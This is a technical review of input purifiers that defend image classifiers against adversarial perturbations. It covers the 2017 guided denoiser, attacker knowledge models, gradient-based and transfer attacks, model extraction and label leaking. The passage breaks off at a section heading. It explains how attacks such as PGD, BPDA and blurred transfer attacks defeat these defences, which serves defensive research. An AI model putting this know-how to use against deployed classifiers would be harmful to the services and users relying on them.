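# Training input purifiers with feedback from the classifier they protect: accuracy gains and information leakage

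## Purifiers, classifier feedback and what an attacker may know

An input purifier is a model that transforms an image before it reaches a classifier, to counteract adversarial perturbations. These are changes to the image that a person would hardly notice but that make a neural network assign the wrong label. A purifier can learn from images alone, much as photo denoising software does. It can also learn from the classifier it protects, because the classifier's answers, internal activations and gradients show which parts of a perturbation affect the label. This feedback focuses training on the errors that affect classification, but it also reveals information about the classifier, which may reach people who should not have it.

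### Adversarial examples

A classifier $f$ turns an image $x$ into a score for each class. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the scores favour classes other than the correct label $y$. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image so that the loss goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

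$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The method keeps only the signs of these rates and moves each pixel value up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of such small perturbations to the number of inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ although no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each moves by 8/255 of its range, the total shift equals that from about 96 values of average weight going from zero to full brightness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one step with $\epsilon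 = 0.25$ raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls any value that has strayed too far from the original back to the limit. The attack often starts from a random point inside the limit. For five test images, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts each and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That was too hopeful about the standard version at least: Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial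 Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that its fixed step size and its usual loss can each make it fail and leave a weak model looking strong.

The usual budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each one by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set this budget for its public leaderboard on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs. Purifier papers such as *PurSAMERE* (2026) still use 8/255.

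Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. It is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its perturbation budget. An attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation within that budget, because a stronger attack may find perturbations that it missed. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, because it counts only images whose correct classification is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation within a stated radius.

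### Why put a purifier in front

With a purifier $P$ in place, users interact with the full pipeline $f(P(x))$. The purifier should barely change a clean image, so that $P(x) \approx x$, and should turn an attacked image into one that $f$ labels correctly. The trainer normally keeps $f$ fixed and adjusts only the purifier's weights, $\phi$.

The main alternative is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself by solving

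$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Adversarial training finds the worst allowed perturbation of each training image, then adjusts the classifier's weights to do well on the perturbed image. This works comparatively well. When Croce and Hein tested some fifty published models, the most robust ones used variants of it.

An operator might still prefer a purifier, partly to save computation. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2019) puts the overhead of adversarial training at 10 to 30 times that of ordinary training, and the operator has to repeat it for every classifier. A purifier outputs an ordinary image, so the same one can protect several classifiers. If the purifier's own training generates fresh attacks at every step, the operator still incurs that overhead,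 though perhaps only once. *Fragile by Design* (2025) also lists independence from the downstream model as an advantage of purification. Retraining the classifier may also be impossible. Companies typically offer a trained network as a remote service that accepts inputs and returns answers, as *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes, and a customer cannot retrain weights on someone else's server.

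These reasons count against using classifier feedback. A purifier trained with feedback from one classifier may work less well with the next one, and an operator without the classifier's weights cannot compute the most useful kinds of feedback.

### What the classifier can return

Feedback ranges from none to full gradients, and the table lists the kinds roughly from least to most revealing. Logits are the raw class scores, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. Internal features are the activations of the classifier's intermediate layers.

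| Feedback | What it lets a trainer compute |
|---|---|
| None | The pixel difference between a purified image and its clean original |
| Top label | Whether the classifier gets a purified image right, but not by how much it missed |
| Probabilities or logits | The loss, the gap between the scores for the clean and the purified image, and (with many queries) an estimate of the loss's slope |
| Internal features | The distance between the clean and the purified image as the classifier represents them partway through |
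| Gradients | The direction in which to move every pixel of the purified image to lower the loss, and so an update for every purifier weight |

Gradients are the most convenient because of the chain rule. Write $z = P_\phi(x)$ for the purified image. The trainer wants to know how the loss changes with the purifier's weights:

$$\nabla_\phi L = \left(\frac{\partial P_\phi(x)}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\top} \nabla_z L(\theta, z, y)$$

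The first factor involves only the purifier, which the trainer has. The second is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to its input, which the gradient sign attack also uses. An interface that returns this gradient to help a trainer reduce the loss is equally useful to an attacker who wants to increase it.

The trainer does not need the classifier's weights for this, only that one vector per image. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) stress in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, that whether the weights are secret and what the interface returns are separate matters, and that the label "black-box" hides the difference.

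Without gradients, a trainer who receives scores can approximate them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a method that draws a random vector $v$ with entries of +1 or −1, evaluates the loss at two nearby points, and forms

$$g = \frac{L(z + \delta v) - L(z - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

Here $\delta$ is a small step. Averaging $g$ over many random vectors gives a usable estimate of the slope. The method was designed as an attack, but someone training a purifier can use the same calculation. It requires two queries per random vector, for every image and every training step. Estimating the slope is even harder when the classifier returns only the top label, because a small change to the image usually leaves the label unchanged, so both queries return the same answer.

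A trainer who can read the classifier's internal features can measure a distance between them, but reducing that distance by gradient descent requires gradients through the classifier's earlier layers. A trainer who uses features therefore usually has the weights too, as with the guided denoiser of 2017.

Part of this ordering follows from logic. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, rank one source of information above another if an efficient procedure can compute the second's answers from the first's. An attacker can compute scores from the weights and the top label from the scores, but cannot reverse either step for a single query. The *SoK* scheme does not rank features and gradients separately, and a gradient does not strictly determine the scores, so the high position of gradients is based on measurements. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), rebuilding a small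 convolutional network for MNIST to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the model's answer. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 100 and 10,000. In the extreme case of a linear model, one gradient is the weight vector.

The discussion so far concerns what a single query reveals, but with enough queries an attacker can sometimes recover a network even from top labels. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) describes how to recover the weights of certain networks from top labels alone, in polynomial time and with polynomially many queries. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this holds in general, because a neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and observing such a neuron in its inactive state becomes exponentially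 harder as networks get deeper. Liu and colleagues have since removed another obstacle by recovering the architecture of every convolutional network they tested, whether they used scores or only top labels. Returning only labels makes a network harder to copy, but a provider should not count on it to make copying impossible.

### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker has the classifier's weights but does not know about the purifier, and so computes perturbations against the classifier $f$ alone. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, called this the zero-knowledge adversary. It is an easy test because, as Uesato and colleagues explain, the defended model can have many adversarial examples of its own and still look robust, provided they differ from those of the bare classifier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial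 Robustness*, called resistance to such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum" and no evidence of robustness to further attacks.

The test remains common, often under other names. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) attacks an ImageNet classifier alone, then passes the resulting images through each purifier. *PurSAMERE* calls the test "gray-box" and reports it alongside stronger ones. Li and colleagues complained in 2019 that many papers ran only oblivious attacks yet claimed white-box robustness.

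A better-informed attacker knows or guesses that a purifier is present but cannot obtain a copy of it. This attacker can train a surrogate for the purifier, the classifier or both, attack the surrogate, and hope that the perturbations transfer to the real system. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests this kind of transfer, using one surrogate purifier for a whole family of defences.

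Other attackers can query the full pipeline and read its outputs. They don't need to know anything about $P$, because the outputs already include its effect. They can estimate gradients with the two-point formula above, or train a copy of the pipeline on the outputs and attack the copy.

A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights of both the purifier and the classifier, and computes perturbations against $f(P(x))$ directly. Under the convention in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), this attacker knows how a randomised defence draws its random numbers but not which ones it will draw. *PurSAMERE*, whose purifier is deterministic, gives the attacker the random seed too.

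These attackers cannot be strictly ranked from weakest to strongest. The oblivious attacker knows everything about $f$ and nothing about $P$, whereas an attacker with query access may know nothing about either but still attacks the two combined. Only the white-box attacker has every advantage. Fenaux and Kerschbaum accordingly treat knowledge of the defence as a separate category from knowledge of the model, and none of the 83 recent attack papers they gathered used any knowledge of the defence.

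A defender should plan for the white-box case. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They allow small secrets that the defender can easily replace and that no one can extract through queries. A trained purifier's weights are not easy to replace, since the defender would have to train another purifier.

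### Three tools for testing

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced as a minimum test for new defences, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses only the model's scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. For 48 of 49 published deterministic models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

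Some purifiers add random noise, so the gradient differs between runs, and a single one misleads the attacker. The attacker can instead average the gradient over many runs on the same image, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Croce and Hein use 20 runs per step.

Other purifiers have no usable gradient, because they include a step that one cannot differentiate or a long internal loop. Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA): run the image through the real purifier, then treat the purifier as the identity function when computing the gradient. Since $P(x) \approx x$, the result is often close enough to steer an attack:

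$$\nabla_x f(P(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=P(\hat{x})}$$

Where the purifier is an ordinary smooth network, the attacker can skip the approximation and differentiate straight through it.

Purifiers are often ineligible for the standard robustness benchmark. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised defences, defences with zero gradients and defences that run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard test measures their robustness reliably. For such purifiers, a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence of robustness, and they need to be tested with attacks designed for the particular defence.

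### Three kinds of leakage

The word "leakage" covers three different problems in this field.

Labels can leak into the purifier if its training signal depends on the correct label, because it may learn to add hints of a class to the image instead of removing the perturbation.

Whoever trains or holds the purifier may learn enough from the classifier's feedback to imitate or attack the classifier.

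An attacker who obtains the purifier, or learns its training method, can target the full pipeline instead of the classifier alone.

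## The guided denoiser of 2017: learning from the classifier's features and logits

In 2017, researchers at Tsinghua University built the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), a purifier that learns from the protected classifier's internal features or logits. It won a large public contest, but within months two other groups had reduced its robust accuracy to zero.

The design addressed a problem that Gu and Rigazio reported in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). They trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, to turn attacked MNIST digits back into the originals. On attacks it had been trained to undo, it cut one simple classifier's error rate from about 100% to 2.3%. But attacking the autoencoder and classifier together, as one network, took smaller perturbations than attacking the classifier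 alone. For their convolutional classifier, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder may have had blind spots of its own because it had learned "without the knowledge of the classification objective".

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, gave the purifier that knowledge.

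### The network and its losses

The purifier is a U-Net. It shrinks the image in stages to pick up large-scale patterns, then enlarges it again, and side connections carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. A plain autoencoder lacks these connections and loses detail. The classifier's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs dropped from 76.7% to 58.3% with a plain autoencoder in front of it, but only to 75.3% with the U-Net.

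The U-Net does not redraw the picture. It estimates the adversarial noise, which the purifier then subtracts from the attacked image $x^*$:

$$\hat{x} = x^* - D(x^*)$$

The obvious way to train it is to compare the purified image with the clean original $x$, pixel by pixel:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \|\hat{x} - x\|_1$$

Liao and colleagues replaced this with a comparison inside the protected classifier:

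$$L_{\text{guided}} = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Here $f_l$ denotes the classifier's activations at layer $l$, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. One version of the denoiser compares activations at the topmost convolutional layer, which give a richer signal, and another compares logits, which are closer to the final answer. Neither version needs the correct label, because the clean image supplies the target. A third version instead applies the classifier's ordinary classification loss to the purified image. This requires the label, so label information can leak into the purifier.

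The protected classifier was Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, and its weights stayed fixed during training. The trainer had access to those weights and backpropagated through them to update the U-Net.

### Error amplification

The case for training with the classifier is that pixel error was a poor guide to whether the classifier would get an image right. On the harder of two sets of attacks at 16/255, the pixel-trained U-Net cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% with no purifier to 13.8%. The plain autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error, 0.0360, yet reached 36.7% accuracy.

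Liao and colleagues called the cause error amplification: a small residue of the attack grows as it passes through the classifier's layers. A linear model is enough to show why the kind of residue matters more than its size. Take a score that is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight equal to +0.05 or −0.05. Suppose the purifier has left an error of 0.003 on each input, less than one of the 255 steps of brightness. If every error has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up:

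$$3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times 0.003 \approx 0.46$$

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.05 \times 0.003 \approx 0.008$$

The pixel loss is the same in both cases, although the first error moves the score about 55 times as far. An attacker picks the signs of a perturbation to match the weights, so whatever an imperfect purifier leaves behind is likely to shift the score a lot, as the first error does. The logit loss in this example is the shift in the score, 0.46 or 0.008, so training on it focuses on reducing the errors that line up with the weights.

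A deep network can amplify a disturbance from layer to layer. To measure this, Liao and colleagues computed, for 30 attacked images, how far the activations at each layer had moved relative to their size on the clean image. With a purifier trained with the pixel loss, the disturbance grew through the layers until it was close to that of the unpurified attack. The logit loss brought the disturbance at the top layer close to that from random noise.

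### Results on ImageNet

For training, Liao and colleagues ran seven attacks on each of 30,000 clean images, 30 from each ImageNet class, which gave 210,000 attacked images. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and versions of it that repeat the step two, four or eight times. They computed these against Inception v3, two other networks, or all three at once, with perturbation budgets drawn at random from 1/255 to 16/255. They generated the whole set before training the purifier and kept it fixed throughout.

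They tested on 10,000 other images with two groups of attacks, one from the same networks as the training attacks and one from Inception v4, which was not used in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Ensemble adversarial training, the leading defence for large images at the time, trains the classifier itself on attacks computed against several networks, without a purifier.

| Defence | Clean images | Training networks, 4/255 | Training networks, 16/255 | Inception v4, 4/255 | Inception v4, 16/255 |
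|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Purifier, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| Purifier, feature loss | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Purifier, logit loss | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Purifier, class-label loss | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

The pixel-trained and logit-trained purifiers have the same architecture and differ only in the loss, so the gap between them fairly measures what the feedback added. Feedback raised accuracy against attacks from the training networks by about 55 percentage points at either budget. The kind of feedback mattered much less. The class-label version did best on familiar attacks but lost the most accuracy on clean images among the three guided purifiers. At 4/255 it also scored higher on attacked images than on clean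 ones, which may be a sign that label information leaked. Liao and colleagues chose the logit version.

The guided purifier also needed much less training than the adversarially trained network. The network had gone through all 1.2 million ImageNet images about 200 times, while the purifier went through its 210,000 images fewer than 30 times. That is nearly forty times fewer image passes, although the purifier relied on a classifier that had already been trained.

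The weakness of these results is in the attacks used to test the purifier. Liao and colleagues labelled the first group "white-box" because its perturbations came from Inception v3 or from a set of networks that included it. None of the perturbations took the purifier into account, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they "should be called oblivious attacks" under Carlini and Wagner's definition. They were weak even as oblivious attacks, since none took more than four steps. The undefended classifier still got about 14% of images right at 16/255, whereas Uesato and colleagues brought an undefended ImageNet classifier to 0% at 2/255 with a properly run PGD. The two attack recipes in this group were also among the seven used for training, so the purifier was tested on new images but not on a new kind of attack. The second group used the same recipes to attack a different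 network.

### What the purifier learned to do

The logit-trained purifier's outputs had more pixel noise than the attacked images it started from. When Liao and colleagues plotted the noise it subtracted against the noise the attacker had added, the two were strongly correlated, so it was removing the attack. But the points scattered widely around the fitted line, and the slope was greater than 1. Perfect removal would give a slope of exactly 1, and the pixel-trained purifier's slope was below that. Liao and colleagues concluded that the logit-trained purifier removes part of the harmful perturbation and also adds a helpful one that pushes the image towards the right answer.

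An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, which the classifier reduces to about a thousand scores. Many changes to the picture therefore leave the scores the same, and the logit loss does not penalise these changes.

Liao and colleagues found that a purifier guided by Inception v3 also protected a ResNet, which has a different design. With this purifier, the ResNet's accuracy was 75.8% at 4/255 and 71.7% at 16/255, compared with 76.1% and 72.9% for a purifier guided by the ResNet itself. On clean images, the Inception-guided purifier lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and the ResNet-guided one by 0.1. A purifier trained on 750 of the 1,000 classes also protected images from the other 250, with 73.9% accuracy at 4/255 and 65.7% at 16/255. These attacks, too, were oblivious, and the undefended ResNet already reached 63.3% at 4/255, so the test at that level could reveal little difference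 between the two guided purifiers. Still, the results reduce the concern that classifier feedback ties a purifier to a single classifier.

The feedback may not have to come from the protected classifier. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, trained purifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 using features from an unrelated network, VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. Against 100-step PGD with a very large budget of 0.2 (51/255), these purifiers kept 83.0% accuracy on MNIST and 38.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.3% and 42.2% for the guided denoiser. The comparison is rough because Sivamani shrank the CIFAR-10 images and turned them grey, and the attacker again knew nothing of the purifier. But if an unrelated network's features work nearly as well, someone training a purifier could get much of this benefit without learning anything about the protected classifier.

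VGG-16 is used only in training, so the deployed pipeline is still a purifier followed by a classifier, and an attacker can differentiate through both. The extra network therefore cannot make an end-to-end attack very difficult, which Sivamani had hoped would be a second benefit.

### The 2017 contest

The guided denoiser owed much of its reputation to a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted attacks, which altered images, or defences, which classified them. An attack could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255, and could not query the defences it would face. The organisers then ran every defence on the output of every attack, using 5,000 secret images. A defence's score was the share of images it classified correctly,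 averaged over all the attacks.

The Tsinghua team's entry averaged the logits of four classifiers, each behind its own feature-guided purifier. The team trained the purifiers on 14 kinds of attack, all at 16/255. The entry came first among 107 defences with a score of 0.9532, ahead of 0.9235 for the runner-up, and ran faster than the other leading entries. Two of the four classifiers had also gone through ensemble adversarial training, so the result was not due to the purifiers alone.

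After the contest, the organisers computed each defence's accuracy against the single attack that lowered it most. The winner scored 0.1184, classifying 592 of 5,000 images correctly, against a submitted attack written without any access to the defence. The best score on this measure was 0.5358, from the entry that had ranked 24th. The contest ranking had averaged accuracy over about 150 attacks, which favoured the winner because it handled the common ones.

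### Attacks on the full pipeline

Because the U-Net is an ordinary smooth network, a white-box attacker can run PGD straight through the full pipeline.

In early 2018, Uesato and colleagues attacked the full pipeline of denoiser and classifier. They first repeated the original kind of test, computing perturbations against the classifier alone. They used a budget of 2/255, half the smallest that Liao and colleagues had tested, and found 75% accuracy, almost the same as on clean images. When they ran PGD on the full pipeline at the same budget, accuracy fell to 0%. They used 1,000 random ImageNet images. The attack started from a random point within the budget, took at most 100 steps and maximised the margin by which a wrong class beat the right one. Many of the attacks in their study needed fewer than ten steps.

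Two months later, Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested the Tsinghua team's released code and trained weights in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They ran standard PGD through the full pipeline at 4/255 "with no modification", and accuracy was again 0%. The attack also succeeded every time when it aimed for randomly chosen target classes. At 4/255, the defence therefore scores about 75% if the attacker leaves the purifier out of the calculation and 0% if the attacker includes it.

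Athalye and Carlini also objected to calling the original tests "white-box". Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still credits the guided denoiser with better robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks. Its account of the method does not mention the 2018 results that corrected earlier claims about the denoiser's robustness.

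### Attackers who never see the purifier

Liao and colleagues had argued that white-box attacks are unlikely in practice and that protection against outsiders matters more. Uesato and colleagues agreed that the guided denoiser was progress in protecting against outsiders. An operator might still have hoped to benefit from the purifier by keeping its weights secret.

The contest returned in 2018 with a maximum perturbation of 32/255, double the earlier limit, and *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) described the attacks that won. Sharma and colleagues tried several attacks on the Tsinghua team's winning entry from the year before. A single gradient sign step fooled it on 18.6% of images, and an iterative attack with momentum, the method that had won the 2017 attack tracks, fooled it on 69.9%. A neural network trained to generate perturbations fooled it on 100%. Its perturbations wiped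 out fine texture and added jigsaw-like patterns, and classifiers tended to label the images "jigsaw puzzle" whatever they showed. The test favoured the attackers somewhat, since two of the entry's four classifiers were among the models they had used to build the attacks.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) provided a cleaner test. Dong, Pang and their colleague Zhu had helped to build the guided denoiser. They observed that defended classifiers rely on different regions of an image from undefended ones, so a perturbation tuned closely to an undefended network tends not to fool a defended one. They therefore optimised the perturbation over many slightly shifted copies of the image. In practice this amounts to blurring the gradient before taking its sign, which makes the perturbation smoother.

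The attacks were computed on four ordinary networks, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and no knowledge of any defence. A single gradient sign step fooled the guided denoiser on 4.9% of images. A strong iterative attack fooled it on 57.7%, and the same attack with blurring fooled it on 82.6%, leaving a robust accuracy of about 17%.

Later attacks need fewer resources. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports a success rate of 90.8% at 16/255 with perturbations computed on only two undefended networks. Researchers now use the guided denoiser mostly to test new transfer attacks, as Liu, Ye and colleagues do in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025). These attacks use a budget of 16/255, whereas 2/255 was enough for white-box attacks with access to the weights. Secrecy therefore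 did make the attacker's job harder, but the defence still failed at the budget its designers had chosen for their contest entry.

### Why the feedback did not protect against new attacks

The training procedure solved

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x^*) \in T} \; \|f_l(P_\phi(x^*)) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

where $T$ is the fixed set of clean and attacked pairs. Unlike adversarial training, this involves no search for the worst perturbation of the current model. The classifier's gradients showed the trainer how to repair the images in $T$, and carried no information about images outside it. Meanwhile the purifier was changing the function under attack. The full pipeline $f(P(x))$ has gradients of its own, and nobody had computed an attack from them until training was over.

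The linear model again shows how large the gap can be. Keep the 3,072 inputs, but let half of the weights have size 0.08 and the other half 0.02, so that the average is still 0.05. A gradient sign attack at 8/255 moves every input in the direction of its weight's sign and shifts the score by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

Suppose that clean images contain nothing resembling this pattern, and that the purifier learns to delete it completely. The logit loss on the training attack is then zero. Now the attacker takes the gradient of the full pipeline. It says to push the heavily weighted inputs in the direction of their signs, as before, and the lightly weighted ones the opposite way. This new pattern has no overlap with the deleted one, so it passes through the purifier untouched and shifts the score by

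$$1{,}536 \times (0.08 - 0.02) \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 2.9$$

Although the purifier removes the training attacks perfectly, an attacker who computes one more gradient can still achieve 60% of the original effect with the same budget. Removing a few more patterns would leave thousands of other directions open. A real U-Net is not linear and can learn far more than a handful of patterns, but the loss does not penalize it for missing directions that the training attacks never used.

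The same reasoning probably explains the success of the blurred attacks. All the attacks in the ImageNet training set took the sign of a raw gradient, which produces fine-grained noise, so the purifier was not trained on smooth perturbations. In tests by Dong and colleagues, blurring alone raised the success rate of one simple iterative attack from 38.6% to 73.3%.

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio blamed the weakness of their stacked network on an autoencoder trained without the classification objective. The guided denoiser was trained with that objective, in the form of features, logits or labels, and a white-box attacker still reduced accuracy to zero with perturbations of 2/255. Missing feedback was therefore at most part of the problem. Gu and Rigazio's remark that an attacker can backpropagate through any preprocessing a defender adds and find new adversarial examples held up better.

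Liao and colleagues recognised that their purifier depended on how well its training set represented possible attacks. For future work, they proposed a broader set or a second network that would generate attacks while the purifier trained. A broader set would still be fixed in advance. Newly generated attacks would make the training representative only if they targeted the purifier as well as the classifier, because attacks on the classifier alone never test the weaknesses that the purifier itself creates.

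## Label leaking and a purifier trained without labels

An attack that uses the correct label can also leave traces of that label in the perturbation. A model trained on such images may learn to rely on those traces instead of the picture, so a purifier can do well on its training attacks without learning to handle attacks that lack them. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls this label leaking.

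### How a perturbation gives away the label

Kurakin and colleagues found the effect in a classifier without a purifier. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs, half of them attacked with a single gradient step, and tested it with the same kind of attack. The table gives its accuracy in per cent under two such attacks. The fast gradient sign method steps away from the correct label. The second attack steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and does not use the correct label.

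| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct label | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Towards the least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

The first attack made the classifier more accurate, which an attack should never do. The classifier misclassified 23.4% of the clean images but only 11.3% of those attacked at 8/255, so the perturbation corrected at least half of its mistakes.

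A linear classifier with two classes shows how this is possible. Let $w_y$ be the weights for the correct class, $w_{y'}$ those for the other class, and $p_y$ the probability that the classifier gives to the correct one. The gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)(w_y - w_{y'})$$

The factor $1-p_y$ is positive, so it disappears when the attacker takes the sign:

$$x' - x = -\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w_y - w_{y'})$$

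The perturbation depends only on the image's class, so a second network that can distinguish the two perturbations can identify the label without using the rest of the image. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the image, so the perturbation indicates the label less clearly, but Kurakin and colleagues thought that one-step attacks still apply "a very simple and predictable transformation" that a model can learn to recognise.

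He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for label leaking in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks at 8/255 until it reached 99.3% accuracy on those attacks, against 75.9% on clean images and 0.1% under PGD. Then they gave each image a random label and computed the one-step perturbation from that label. A network that classified by image content would predict the random label at most about 10% of the time. This network predicted it up to about 40% of the time, and a network trained at 16/255 did so more than 90% of the time. Removing one channel from the first layer of the 8/255 network cut its accuracy on one-step attacks to 13.0% and hardly affected its accuracy on clean images.

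### Remedies and their limits

For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the correct label with the network's prediction. They found that label leaking vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because many small steps produce a more varied pattern. For training, they preferred a step towards the least likely class or a random one. Training with predicted labels helped little. The network classified 40% to 43% of images correctly under the one-step attack, compared with 37% to 41% for a network with no adversarial training.

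Stopping the label leak did not make the network robust either. The network trained on steps towards the least likely class had 1.5% accuracy against an attack that took many such steps with a maximum perturbation of 16/255, barely above the 0.7% of an ordinary network.

Leaving out the correct label may not always stop the leak. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking in networks trained on attacks that did not use the correct label, and argues that any training on one-step attacks can produce the effect. When the attack uses the network's predicted label instead, part of the reason is that a correct prediction is the same as the correct label, which makes the two versions of the attack identical.

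### When the model is a purifier

Suppose a trainer attacks the protected classifier $f$ with one gradient step and trains the purifier $P$ on the classification loss:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)), \qquad \min_\phi L(f(P_\phi(x^*)), y)$$

The label $y$ appears in both formulas. The purifier receives an image whose perturbation encodes $y$, and the loss is low for any output that $f$ classifies as $y$. The purifier can therefore learn to infer $y$ from the perturbation and add its own perturbation that favours the right class, without restoring the image. The guided denoiser of 2017 showed that purifiers do learn to add helpful perturbations. A fixed classifier probably makes the encoding easier to learn, because the perturbation for a given image never changes, whereas in adversarial training it changes as the network's weights are updated.

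Removing the label from the loss only partly closes this channel. A purifier trained to reproduce the classifier's logits for the clean image can still lower its loss by reading the code, because those logits usually favour the correct class.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, warn that label leaking can make a purifier overfit to its training attack and do worse on new attacks. An attacker could also exploit label leaking by computing the one-step perturbation from a wrong label, which may make the purifier push the image towards that label, much as He and colleagues' classifier followed random labels.

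The usual symptom of label leaking is accuracy close to or above the clean level on the training attack, with much lower accuracy on other attacks. Neither sign is enough alone, because a purifier that really removes a perturbation also brings accuracy close to the clean level, and one that has overfitted to a fixed set of attacks also fails on new ones, with or without a leak. The random-label test is more specific. It computes the training attack from random labels and counts how often the full pipeline outputs those labels.

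The class-label version of the guided denoiser shows the first sign of label leaking, since it did better on familiar attacks at 4/255 than on clean images. But it did almost as well on attacks computed from a network outside its training set. Those attacks were weak, but the results on them don't indicate a serious leak.

### Attacking features instead of labels

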